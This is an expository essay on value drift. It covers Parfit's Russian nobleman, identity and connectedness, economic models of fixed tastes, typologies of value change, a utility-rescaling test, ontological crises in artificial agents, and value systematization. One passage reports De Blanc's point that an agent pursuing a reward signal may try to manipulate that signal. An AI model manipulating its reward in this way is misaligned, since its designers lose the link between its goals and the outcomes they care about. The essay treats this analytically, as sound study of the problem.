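# Value drift: judging whether an agent's later values are still its own

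## The question and the terms it needs

Value drift is a change in what an agent cares about that the agent neither chose nor made for reasons it recognised. It is one kind of value change, which philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists have studied under several names and computer scientists now study in AI systems. People who have to deal with a changed agent often need to know whether its old values survive in another form or are gone, and whether the new ones are really its own.

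In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard the man who then asks for her consent as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals, asks her to revoke the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

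Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly refuse. She loved and married the young man and gave him her word, and doing what her husband now wants would seem to her a betrayal. Her case differs from that of someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend's begging does not count because addiction clouds his judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Odysseus's, but there is no doubt that he is the same person. The middle-aged Russian's judgement is clear. Most people believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, whatever its wording. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he later orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. If the wife accepts all this and still thinks she must keep her promise, it can only be because she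 thinks her husband is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made it.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that the husband has lost little besides his socialism. He keeps his memories, character traits and other projects, and the wife made her promise to the whole young man, not only to the socialist in him. Beck also takes the talk of death literally. Marriage vows lapse when a spouse dies, so the wife would now be a widow, with no standing under a document that requires a wife's consent. Parfit, however, likens the loss of the ideals to a death only in some ways, and his theory of identity allows for earlier and later selves within one person's life.

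### Three questions

Part of the wife's difficulty is that she faces three questions at once. The first is whether the man in front of her is the same agent she made her promise to (an agent is anything that acts for ends, such as a person, a group or an AI system). The second is whether he holds the same values. The third is whether his present values are his own or merely the product of age, comfort and the company of other landowners. The young man had treated these as one question when he reasoned that a change in his values would make him a different, and corrupt, man.

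An agent can remain the same agent while its values change. Parfit mentions the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis. His values changed radically, yet his biographers treat him as one person, and few people think his love of poverty was imposed on him. It is also possible for two agents to share the same values. In another of Parfit's examples, a machine scans a man on Earth and builds a Replica of him on Mars, while the original lives on for a few days. The Replica loves the same wife and has the same intentions, including finishing the same book. But they are two separate agents, who can talk to each other by two-way television, and when one pinches himself the other feels nothing.

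Whether an agent's values are its own is a separate question from whether it is the same agent and whether its values have changed. A contributor to an online discussion, *Is value drift net positive net negative or neither*, imagines someone worn down by years of propaganda until he loves the "Dear Leader", and someone who adopts an opinion because he has half noticed that it carries high status. In each case the agent is the same, the values have changed, and there is reason to doubt that the new ones are his. The same doubt can arise when values stay constant. A man whose teachers raised him from infancy to revere the Leader may have the same values at sixty as at ten, but few would conclude from this that he came by them freely.

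### Values, change, drift and loss

A value is something an agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting, steadily enough to guide its choices, so a passing craving is not a value. An agent holds a final value for its own sake and an instrumental value only as a means to something else. Parfit distinguishes ultimate from instrumental aims in the same way, and remarks that being rich is an ultimate aim only for misers. A miser and his thrifty neighbour may save the same amount with the same care, so no one could tell from a record of what they pursue that only the miser wants the money for its own sake.

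*Value change* is any difference between an agent's earlier and later values, however it arose. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that such changes may be gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and may come from outside the agent, from within, or from nothing in particular. In its notice of a book by Pettigrew, the University of Bristol gives examples of changes that follow from decisions, such as becoming a parent or moving to a new country, and of changes that come with age, such as shifts in political views.

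*Value drift* is value change that the agent neither chose nor made for reasons it recognised. *Value loss* occurs when a value disappears or weakens and no later value keeps what mattered in it. Drift and loss often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, if someone's taste for church music widens over twenty years into a love of all choral singing, without her noticing, her values have drifted but she has lost none of them. Someone who deliberately rids himself of ambition has lost a value without drifting.

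Parfit says only that the Russian's ideals fade, which suggests both. If the man had instead read and argued his way out of socialism, that would be value change and possibly a loss, but not drift. Or suppose he remained devoted to the peasants but came to believe that moneylenders would take the land from them within a year, so he wanted to spend the rents from it on schools for them. He would then have given up an instrumental value but kept the final one, and his wife would have much less reason to think herself disloyal if she consented.

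Asking whether an agent still has the same values requires saying what "the same" means. Parfit distinguishes two kinds of sameness. Things are *numerically identical* when they are one thing, and *qualitatively identical* when they are exactly alike. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one red, it is still the same ball, though it is no longer exactly like the ball it was yesterday. When people say that someone is no longer the same person since his accident, they use both notions, because they mean that the same man now has a different character.

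Both numerical and qualitative sameness matter when we ask whether an agent is the same, but only qualitative sameness can matter when we ask about its values. The Replica's love for the wife is exactly like the original's, but there are two loves, one in each man. Even if an attitude could persist through a single life as one numerically identical thing, as the billiard ball does, its qualities could still change. A devotion to the peasants that slowly turned into a devotion to the estate would be one attitude throughout, like the repainted ball, but its persistence would do the peasants no good. To ask whether an agent has the same values is therefore to ask how closely its later values resemble its earlier ones, and they can be more or less alike, and alike in some respects but not others. Hardly anyone's values at fifty are exactly like their values at twenty, so in practice the question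 is whether they are alike enough in the respects that matter.

The two kinds of sameness may still be connected. Parfit notes a view on which some changes of quality are so great that the person ceases to exist and someone else takes his place. The young Russian held that view about himself. He may have been right, but the change in his values doesn't show this without further argument. "Earlier self" and "later self" therefore mean here only the agent before and after the change, with no assumption that these are two beings.

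### The missing neutral standpoint

An agent judges its values by those same values, so when they change, its standard of judgement changes too, and each self may end up approving only of itself. The young Russian calls the older man corrupt, and the older man would presumably call him naive. Both can be sincere, but each is relying on the values in dispute.

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, reports on a person who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. As "Old Person" he had preferred not to have the preferences of "New Person", but as New Person he seems to approve of having them. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" He could not have settled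 the matter in advance either. According to a 2021 post on the Oxford University Press blog, she calls the pool of resources people draw on to make decisions their "rationality base". Big decisions alter that base, so anyone who weighs the pros and cons beforehand does so from a mindset that the choice is about to change.

The later self has lived on both sides of the change, which is a reason to let it judge, but its approval may itself be a product of the change. This problem affects a similar test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without taking any option away. Roughly, a nudge is legitimate if the person, thinking clearly afterwards, is glad of it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) takes up an objection that Sunstein himself had raised with the philosopher L. A. Paul. In their example, a government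 nudges a person who prefers to stay childless into adopting, knowing that a bond with the child will reverse the preference. The new parent is glad afterwards, so the nudge passes the test. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong verdict, because the parent approves of the nudge only as a result of the change in values it caused.

He adds a harsher example, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty; if she waits three months, the danger will be gone. If she does not wait, she will come to love that child and prefer having it to having any other, so she will be glad she did not wait, but that later gladness is a bad reason for not waiting.

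The earlier self has no better claim to decide. An example on the Oxford University Press blog is a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer is eighty. A buyer who loves the place and consults only present values will pay a high price, though the person who gets to use the pass can be expected to care little for it. Pettigrew argues that requiring both selves to agree, which looks fairer, also fails. In the Russian's case it would yield no verdict, because the two disagree. A compromise between past, present and future values needs a rule for weighting them, and each self can be expected to prefer a rule that favours its own values.

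The problem is worst when a final value has changed and little else remains that both selves accept. When only instrumental values have changed, both selves still share the end and can settle their disagreement by finding out the facts. It is also rare for all of an agent's values to change. If Beck is right about what the Russian keeps, the older man can weigh his lost ideal against loyalties he still shares with his younger self. Outsiders may not be neutral either; for example, a wife who is still a socialist will think he has been corrupted, while a neighbouring landowner will think he has come to his senses.

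### What other writers mean by "value drift"

Many authors use the term for any change in values. The EA Forum's *Value drift* page defines it as change in the values of an individual or a community. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the means available. Drift in this sense can be welcome, since people may grow wiser. The page also gives the example of learning that your future self is at the opposite end of the political spectrum, which would make some people recoil.

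Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, often uses the term just as broadly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use it for any shift, intended or not, in the values a model expresses during training. Their example is a model that is neutral when asked about stopping immigration but takes a definite position after further training. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studies drift in personas, characters with assigned values that a model plays in a simulated society. Those values may or may not be the model's own. The paper compares a persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. By the stricter of two criteria, between 1.9 and 6.4 percent of personas drifted, depending on the model.

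Engineers more often speak of "goal drift", usually meaning something unintended. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes it as an agent's tendency to stray progressively from the objective it was first given, through omissions as well as acts. For example, an investment agent with a "green" mandate may buy stocks that violate it or fail to sell those it already holds. This definition compares the agent's behavior with somebody else's instruction, so an agent that never adopted the instruction as a value could show goal drift without any change in its own values. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also describes distinguishing goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives, as an open challenge. AI systems can also change people's values, and *The Value Change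 Problem (sequence)* says they should neither cause such change illegitimately nor prevent it where it is legitimate.

Effective altruists use the term much more narrowly. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* uses it to mean that people become less motivated over time to do altruistic things; moving to another cause or another method of doing good does not count. Critics within the movement object that this covers only one direction of change, since nobody says that a selfish person who becomes generous has drifted. They also object that much of the discussion is about people leaving the community, which someone can do without changing any values. The evidence tends to be about conduct, which can change for reasons other than a change in values. A donor may stop giving because she took a pay cut to work for a charity, or because she had always planned to give most early in her career.

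Others reply that these writers were discussing fellow members and cared in practice about whether the donations and the work continued. This is a fair defence of the research but a weaker one of the name, and some who make it would now rather say "drop-out rate". The word "drift" also does some harm because it suggests a loss of control, so people who hear it applied to every departure from altruism may come to distrust a change of mind they reached by thinking.

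To judge a changed agent, we first have to establish which values we are comparing, how we are describing them, and whether one agent holds both sets. We then measure how far the values have moved and ask whether the old ones have been lost or continue in a successor. Only after that is it worth asking whether the new values are the agent's own. The tests for this are how the change came about, whether the agent endorses the result (approves, on reflection, of holding these values), and the direction of the change. These tests can give different answers, and whoever is judging must then still decide what to do.

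## Deciding which values to compare and how to describe them

Whether an agent's values count as changed can depend on how we describe them. Suppose someone says that Parfit's Russian never cared about the peasants as such, and always wanted the respect of the people around him. In his youth those people were radicals, who would have been impressed if he gave away the land. In middle age they are landowners, who would think him a fool for doing so. On this description, his values have stayed the same and only the people around him have changed.

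### Fixed tastes and changing circumstances

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (roughly, "there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) assume that everyone has much the same tastes and keeps them. They propose to explain widespread or lasting behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skills and information rather than by changes in taste.

One of Stigler and Becker's examples is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They reply that the listener wants "music appreciation", which he produces for himself out of time and skill. His utility function, the numerical description of his preferences, covers appreciation and everything else he consumes, and it never changes. But each hour of listening adds to his skill, or "music capital", so a later hour yields more appreciation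 than an earlier one did. Because appreciation now takes him less time, he consumes more of it, as he would buy more apples if they became cheaper. The same model explains why educated people listen to more of this music, since schooling adds to the capital, and why the devotion may weaken in old age, when few years remain to benefit from practice.

With heroin, by contrast, each dose reduces the user's future capacity for what Stigler and Becker call "euphoria", so he may take more and more of the drug and get less and less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker treat habit similarly. Old people adapt less than young people to a lasting change in the world around them, but this need not mean that they value different things. They have more knowledge and skill tied to the former way of life, and less time to profit from learning a new one.

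This is quite believable for the music lover, who may have wanted the same thing at his first concert as at his hundredth and simply become better at getting it. But anyone who is free to choose the underlying good can explain away any change. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe a two-step strategy for doing this. The first step is to describe the options so finely that preferences among them could have stayed fixed, and the second is to attribute every apparent change to new information. On this account, someone who loved shoulder pads in the 1980s and now hates them has always wanted social distinction and has merely learned that shoulder pads no longer confer it.

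Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such a description is often available, but they object that it credits people with beliefs and preferences about far more things than they plausibly have views on, and that its assumptions about hidden goods can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. There is also reason to expect some tastes to change. Heroin affects the brain, as do growing up and pregnancy, though less dramatically. If preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if none of the basic ones ever changed. Their view also fits ordinary speech. Callahan (2001) remarks in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an article that borrows its title from the economists, that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would simply say that his tastes had changed.

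Stigler and Becker say that the thesis that tastes are fixed cannot be proved directly, and that economists should adopt it if it yields better explanations than its rival. It is therefore a research policy and is not evidence about any particular person. Anyone who claims that the Russian only ever wanted respect needs evidence from his youth, for example that he used to drop opinions when his friends laughed at them.

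A description can also be too coarse, making values appear to change when they haven't. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses the example of choosing between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer". Most people have no settled preference between these, because it depends on the time of day, the food and the weather. If we wrote down only the name of the drink, their preferences would appear to reverse between breakfast and supper. The usual remedy is to include everything that matters to the agent in the description. But too much detail hides real changes, so a workable rule is to include whatever mattered to the earlier self, on evidence from before the change, and to leave out anything whose only purpose is to make the two selves agree.

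### What changed underneath

After settling on a description, we need to find out how deep the change goes. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived from fundamental preferences, which is nearly the same as distinguishing instrumental from final values. A preference is derived if it rests on another preference together with a belief, and fundamental if it rests on no further preference. If the Russian turned against giving the land away solely because he had come to fear the moneylenders, only a derived preference would have changed.

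New information can change fundamental preferences as well as derived ones. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a sociable person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loved and afterwards loses her liking for company. She lost a fundamental preference, because the news made her stop wanting company without giving her any reason to think it was a poor means to something else she wanted.

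Decision theorists have models for both kinds of change. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three. In the first, only the agent's information changes. In the second, its initial beliefs can also change, and in the third, its fundamental desires can change as well. If the Russian has stopped caring about the peasants for their own sake, only the third model can describe the change.

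Dietrich and List (2011) offer another possibility in *A model of non-informational preference change*. They represent each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. Preferences can change when different dimensions come to matter, even if the agent has learned nothing. The young Russian might look at the estate and think of the rents that the peasants pay, while the older man thinks of the house where his children grew up, though each of them knows both facts. On this description, the rents might start to move the older man again if he had to collect them in person, which "he no longer cares about the peasants" seems to rule out.

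### Kinds of value change

A list of the ways values can change helps to distinguish cases. Van de Poel (2018) proposed one for engineers in *Design for value change*, because the values relevant to a technology may shift while people are using it. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives a later version with five kinds of change. The first three examples below come from the Delft researchers.

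| Kind of change | Example | Does the old value persist? |
|---|---|---|
| New value | Designers of energy technology begin to care about sustainability | Yes, though it now has a competitor |
| Changed relevance | Health begins to count in the design of wind turbines | Yes; people already held it and now apply it to something new |
| Changed priority | Car makers who put the driver's safety first give more weight to people outside the car | Yes, but the agent trades it off differently |
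| Changed conception | People who took privacy to mean being left alone come to see it as control over information about themselves | Only if the new conception keeps what mattered in the old one |
| Changed specification | A household that cares about sustainability decides that recycling is not enough and gives up flying | Yes; the household has revised only what it requires |

How we classify a value change also depends on how we describe it. 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, gives wind turbines as a case of changed relevance, since their continued use brought new information about their effects on health. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, use turbine noise to illustrate how new values emerge. Both descriptions are reasonable, because people already valued health, but it was new to the list that turbine designers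 worked from. The same is true of explainability. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, presents it as a new value that people articulated in response to opaque machine learning. But people turned down for a loan wanted to know why long before computers made the decision, so we could equally say that an existing value had become relevant to machine learning.

Car safety is a harder case. If driver safety and pedestrian safety are two values, carmakers have changed their priorities. If both are parts of one value, safety, the makers still hold that value and have only specified it more fully. The choice affects the verdict because a change in priorities means the makers will now give up some driver protection they would once have insisted on, while "a fuller specification" sounds as if they had given up nothing. It is safer here to treat the two separately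 and ask what happened to each.

*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) describes a similar list that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew up in 1967: people acquire and abandon values; values become more or less widespread in a society; people rescale some values in relation to others; they redeploy a value by extending it to new things; and they "restandardize" it by changing the scale on which they judge whether they have achieved it. Acquisition corresponds to van de Poel's new value, rescaling to changed priority, redeployment roughly to changed relevance, and restandardization to one sort of changed specification. Changed conception has no clear counterpart in Rescher's list. Van de Poel does not list abandonment separately, which is a serious gap for anyone whose main worry is that an agent has lost a value.

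Rescher's other addition, redistribution, concerns groups. A society's values can change even if none of its members change their minds, because older members die and younger ones start with different values. Nickel describes a related pattern that he calls emergent change. His example is Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s, who discovers the internet and begins a second life there with its own values, such as open access. Jones does not give up any earlier value to adopt these. Nickel adds that subgroups may change in different directions or from different starting points, so a single account of "society's values" fits none of them very well. When the agent is a group, we therefore have to say whether we are comparing what most members value, what its rules require, or what a particular member values. These can differ. Nickel notes that when Norwegians gave up the formal word for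 "you" in the 1970s, some may have gone along while still valuing formality, because they could no longer use the word and sound natural.

All of this is about what people actually value. Whether what is truly valuable can change is a separate question, and van de Poel distinguishes the two in *Understanding value change* (2022).

### A formal test of sameness

For agents whose preferences we can put into numbers, decision theory has an exact test of whether two utility functions, U and V, express the same preferences. They do if V = aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Fahrenheit and Celsius are related in this way, and they describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

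Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 to three outcomes, A, B and C. We offer it a choice between B for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of C and a 40 percent chance of A. The gamble's expected utility, found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results, is 0.6. That is more than 0.5, so the agent gambles. Later we find that its utilities are 10, 15 and 20. The gamble now has an expected utility of 16 and B has a utility of 15, so the agent gambles again. Each new utility is ten times the old one, plus ten, so the agent will make the same choice as before between any two gambles on these outcomes.

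Now suppose that the later utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1. The agent still ranks C above B and B above A, and it would still choose C over B if it could have either for certain. But B is now worth 0.8 and the gamble only 0.6, so the agent takes B. Its preferences have changed, and someone who had only asked it to rank the three outcomes would have missed it. What has moved is the position of B between the other two. In the first two cases B lies halfway from A to C, and in the third it lies four-fifths of the way. Rescaling never alters that proportion. (Rescher's "rescaling" of one value in relation to another is a different thing, and does alter it.)

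In this test, the size of the numbers means nothing by itself, so the agent with utilities of 10, 15 and 20 does not care ten times as much as it used to. If everything came to matter half as much to someone, the test would show no change, even though people who say they have lost their old passion often mean something like this. In practice, the fading is seldom so even. If a man's idealism fades while his love of comfort does not, the balance between them shifts, and the test will show the change.

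A changed choice doesn't always mean a changed utility function either. Strohmaier and Messerli consider someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and failing is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. If she thinks she has a 40 percent chance of getting in, applying has an expected utility of 2, so she should apply. If her estimate fell to 30 percent, the expected utility would be −1 and she shouldn't apply, even though she would want a place as much as before. So we have to know what an agent believes before we can infer a change in its values from a change in its choices.

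We also can't tell from the numbers why B rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent may have grown fonder of B, or it may have become more cautious about gambles in general. A standard utility function represents both changes with the same number. To learn whether a friend has come to love her quiet job or has only lost her nerve, we would have to ask about other gambles or ask her directly. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, so measuring the size of a change is a separate problem.

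### When the picture of the world changes

The rescaling test assumes that the earlier and later selves assign utilities to the same outcomes, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a woman leaves out food every evening for her grandfather's ghost, then stops believing in ghosts. As she now sees the world, there is no ghost to feed. She might decide that she had really cared about remembering him and keep up the custom, or she might conclude that there was never anything there to care about.

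De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of its environment. In De Blanc's example, an artificial agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The agent cannot plan until it translates its goal into the new model.

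One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the range of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind and tries to maximise the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

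He therefore proposes a procedure for carrying a utility function from an old model into a new one, where both models have a finite number of states. The agent cannot observe its state directly. Each action takes it to another state with certain probabilities, and it then receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It assigns a utility of 1 to standing at the right end and 0 to standing anywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

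The procedure looks for two translations, one from the new five-square model into the old four-square model and one back. The first gives, for each of the five squares, the probability that it corresponds to each of the original four. A good pair of translations lets either model stand in for the other. To check this, the procedure starts from a square in the five-square model, translates it into the four-square model, works out what moving right would do there, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to what the five-square model predicts directly. The procedure repeats this comparison for moving left, for every starting square, and for round trips that start in the four-square model. It also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict.

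De Blanc scores each comparison with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He adds up the scores and looks for the pair of translations with the lowest total. His program starts with random translations and keeps making small changes that lower the total. This kind of search can get stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result.

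The last step is to read off the new utilities. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probability that the new state corresponds to each old one:

U_new(s) = Σ P(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over all old states o.

In the best translation, the two ends of the long corridor correspond to the two ends of the short one. The long corridor's second square corresponds to the short one's second, and its fourth to the short one's third. Its middle square is split almost evenly between the short corridor's second and third. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and all the other squares get 0. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would have expected.

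This is an easy case, because the thing the agent valued is still there. De Blanc's translation works less well if the agent wanted to stand on the second square from the left. In a corridor of four squares, that is also the third square from the right. In a corridor of five, these are different squares, and nothing in the agent's old values determines which of them it wanted. The translation gives the second square from the left a utility of 1 and the third from the right, which is now the middle square, a utility of about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but it is hard to argue that the agent wanted this all along.

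De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intends it as a first attempt. It is too slow for large models, covers only models with finitely many states, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. He also leaves open how it might handle time steps of different lengths. More fundamentally, the method matches states by how they behave and how they look to the sensors, so it cannot distinguish two states that behave alike but differ in what made one of them worth wanting. It also returns the best translation it finds, however poor. It would therefore give the ghost-feeding woman a new goal without showing whether that goal had anything to do with her grandfather, though a large remaining mismatch between the models would at least be a warning.

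De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since they evidently manage it somehow. Even an agent determined to preserve its utility function has to choose how to translate that function into a new model of the world when its model changes, and so has to decide what preserving it would mean.

### Values reorganised under simpler principles

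An agent may also reorganise its values without any crisis. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematization* for the process of coming to treat earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, someone who cares about her friends, hates cruelty to animals and gives to famine relief may come to see all three as ways of caring about welfare.

Ngo thinks agents are pushed in this direction by a liking for simplicity and by gaps in their picture of the world. Because every agent's picture is incomplete, its values give unclear or conflicting answers in new situations, and an agent that wants clear answers has to clarify and reconcile them. For example, many people believe it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five. They may also believe that killing with a lever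 is no better than killing with one's hands. These beliefs conflict, so they have to revise at least one, and deciding which usually means looking for a more general principle.

One critic objects that an agent has no reason to change a value just because it has found a broader principle that covers it. If an agent loves two particular people and discovers that the best way to protect them is to promote everyone's welfare, it will do so only as a means, and the two people will still come first. When a value is clear, rests on an accurate picture of its object and conflicts with nothing else the agent values, learning how that object fits into the wider world should not change the value. Ngo agrees, but thinks that few real values meet those conditions. The critic also points out that a preference for simplicity must have limits, because the simplest set of values is an empty one.

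The two also disagree about what to call the result. In one of Ngo's examples, someone wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, which happens to be the gear that drives the piston. Later he wants whatever gear drives the piston to keep turning, and does not mind if a mechanic swaps the original for a copy. Ngo thinks this person has switched from valuing a physical object to valuing a function. The critic thinks he may have valued the function all along and only found this out when he first considered a swap.

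As long as nobody replaces the gear, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. A general principle and the particular values it grew out of also predict the same behaviour in familiar cases, so agreement there is weak evidence that the old values survive. Cases where the principle and the old values conflict are more informative. If the woman who now believes in welfare would abandon an old friend as soon as she could do slightly more good for two strangers, she now values her friend only as a means, and one of her earlier final values is gone. If she would stay with the friend and decide that the principle needed an exception, the principle was only a summary of her particular values. In the first case, the critic can still say that she never cared about the friend in the way she thought, but he needs evidence from before the change, as does anyone who says that the Russian only ever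 wanted respect.

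## Whether a changed person is still the same agent

A person's values can fade only if that person still exists to hold the new ones. If the middle-aged landowner is literally someone else, the young Russian's socialism ended rather than faded, because he ceased to exist and a man with other values took his place. So before we measure how far someone's values have moved, we need to know whether the same agent held both the earlier and the later ones.

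### Chains of connections

Parfit starts from direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait that a person keeps is also a connection, so someone who loses a value has one fewer connection to their earlier self. Parfit calls the holding of these connections *connectedness*. It comes in degrees, because there might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one.

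Parfit doesn't think anyone can define precisely how many psychological connections are enough for someone to be the same person over time. But he proposes that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. He calls this *strong connectedness*. If a boy is the same person as a later student, and the student is the same person as a later landowner, then the boy is the same person as the landowner. Strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, so it can't be identity. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, who was strongly connected to himself the day before that, and so on, yet he had few memories of his experiences of twenty years earlier. He therefore defines *continuity* as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. On the psychological view of identity, which he develops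 from John Locke's, a person today is the same as a person in the past if the two are continuous.

Suppose a man has 10,000 psychological features and each day replaces one in every thousand, chosen at random. He keeps 99.9 percent of them from one day to the next, far more than the half needed to keep the chain unbroken. After a little under two years he has about half of his original features, and after twenty years about seven. He is still fully continuous with his earlier self, but hardly connected to him. Likewise, if he has ten final values and replaces one of the original ten every four years, none of them will be left after forty years, even though he never changed more than one at a time.

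Even a sudden change of values need not break psychological continuity. If Parfit's Russian had woken one morning without his ideals, he would still have had his memories, his skills and most of his beliefs and habits. By a simple count, these would easily make up more than half of the usual connections from one day to the next. Parfit evidently doesn't think all connections matter equally to the person who stands to lose them, since he says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a "quite different and obnoxious character". But his threshold for strong connectedness is a number of connections, so the Russian would still meet it.

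Parfit adds two conditions. First, nobody else can be continuous with the earlier person. This rules out copies, and is more pressing for AI systems than for people. Second, the continuity must have the right kind of cause. On what he calls the narrow version of the psychological view, only normal causes count. A man's character can change radically through ageing or his own deliberate efforts without losing its continuity, but not through direct tampering with his brain. Parfit prefers the wide versions, which allow any reliable cause or any cause at all. He compares artificial eyes, which might give a blind person experiences just like sight. These would be just as good as seeing, even if someone insisted that they didn't count as seeing because their cause was abnormal.

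In some cases there may be no answer to whether someone is the same person. Parfit compares such cases to a club that stops meeting, whose members form a club with the same name and rules some years later. If the original club had no rule for restarting after a lapse, it is neither true nor false that this is the same club, and someone who knew everything the members had done would have nothing left to find out. The Russian's case differs because his continuity is uninterrupted. He is the same person, though his connectedness to the young man has weakened.

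Parfit thinks this weakening of connectedness matters in its own right. He could stop loving everyone he now loves without any break in continuity, and he would greatly regret it. He also wants his life to have some unity rather than be a string of episodes with different concerns. But less connectedness is not always worse. He imagines hypnosis that rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. Much of him would be gone, but he would consider the change an improvement overall. The value of a change to someone therefore depends both on how much of him remains and on what he thinks of the features he gains or loses.

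### The promise to an earlier self

Since connectedness comes in degrees, Parfit suggests that we can divide a life into successive selves, drawing a line wherever character, convictions or style of life has changed markedly. His earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, compares this to how historians write about medieval and post-imperial England. Historians choose where to draw the lines, but one division may express more of the truth than another.

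On this way of speaking, the Russian's wife made her promise to a self for whom the socialist ideals were essential. Only that self could release her, but he would not want to unless he lost his ideals, and then he would no longer exist. She is like someone who promised a man, now dead, to help his children.

Parfit holds more generally that weaker connections can weaken a person's obligations and reduce what they deserve. He imagines a man of ninety, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment. He claims that his theory of identity makes such judgements more plausible, not that it entails them.

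Beck argues that Parfit's own principles undermine his verdict on the Russian. If the two selves are so distinct that the older man cannot release the wife from a promise to the younger, then the younger man should not be able to bind the older either. Yet the young man signs away land that his later self will inherit. To keep the verdict, Beck says, Parfit would need a new concept of promising that lets one self bind another.

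This does not show that the wife is free of her promise. The young man asks for a promise and signs a document, but he promises nothing himself, and his wife's promise binds only her. Parfit also says only that it is plausible that people cannot bind their later selves, and he allows in the essay that later selves may inherit commitments, as children do on some views. But Beck's objection raises a difficulty about the land. If the landowner is too distinct from the young man to speak for him, it is hard to see what right the young man had to give away the landowner's estate. The wife has promised to help one man give away what another will own, and she ought to count that against keeping her word.

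Beck's next objection is that the wife has changed too. About twenty years have passed since she made the promise, and Parfit himself says that connections weaken over such a period. If the husband is now a new self, the wife presumably is too, and her earlier self's promise does not bind her. Beck admits that this may be too quick, and it is, because Parfit calls the husband a new self only after he has lost ideals he had declared essential. Time alone would not be enough, and the wife has lost no comparable ideals. Parfit expects such cases to arise when the person who received a promise changes much more than the person who made it. Still, the wife's connections to the young bride must have weakened, so on Parfit's principles her obligation should have weakened too, which his description of the case leaves out.

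Beck's best objection is that the husband has lost his socialism but kept much else. If the authority to release someone from a promise depends on connectedness, he should retain some of that authority. The wife then has a partial obligation, and the husband has a partial power to cancel it. Beck says nobody can tell whether the two cancel out. Parfit could reply that the ideals matter more than the other connections because the young man said so and because the promise was about them. The wife could reasonably think this, but then the young man's view of himself and the content of the promise decide the case, and the amount of connectedness matters little.

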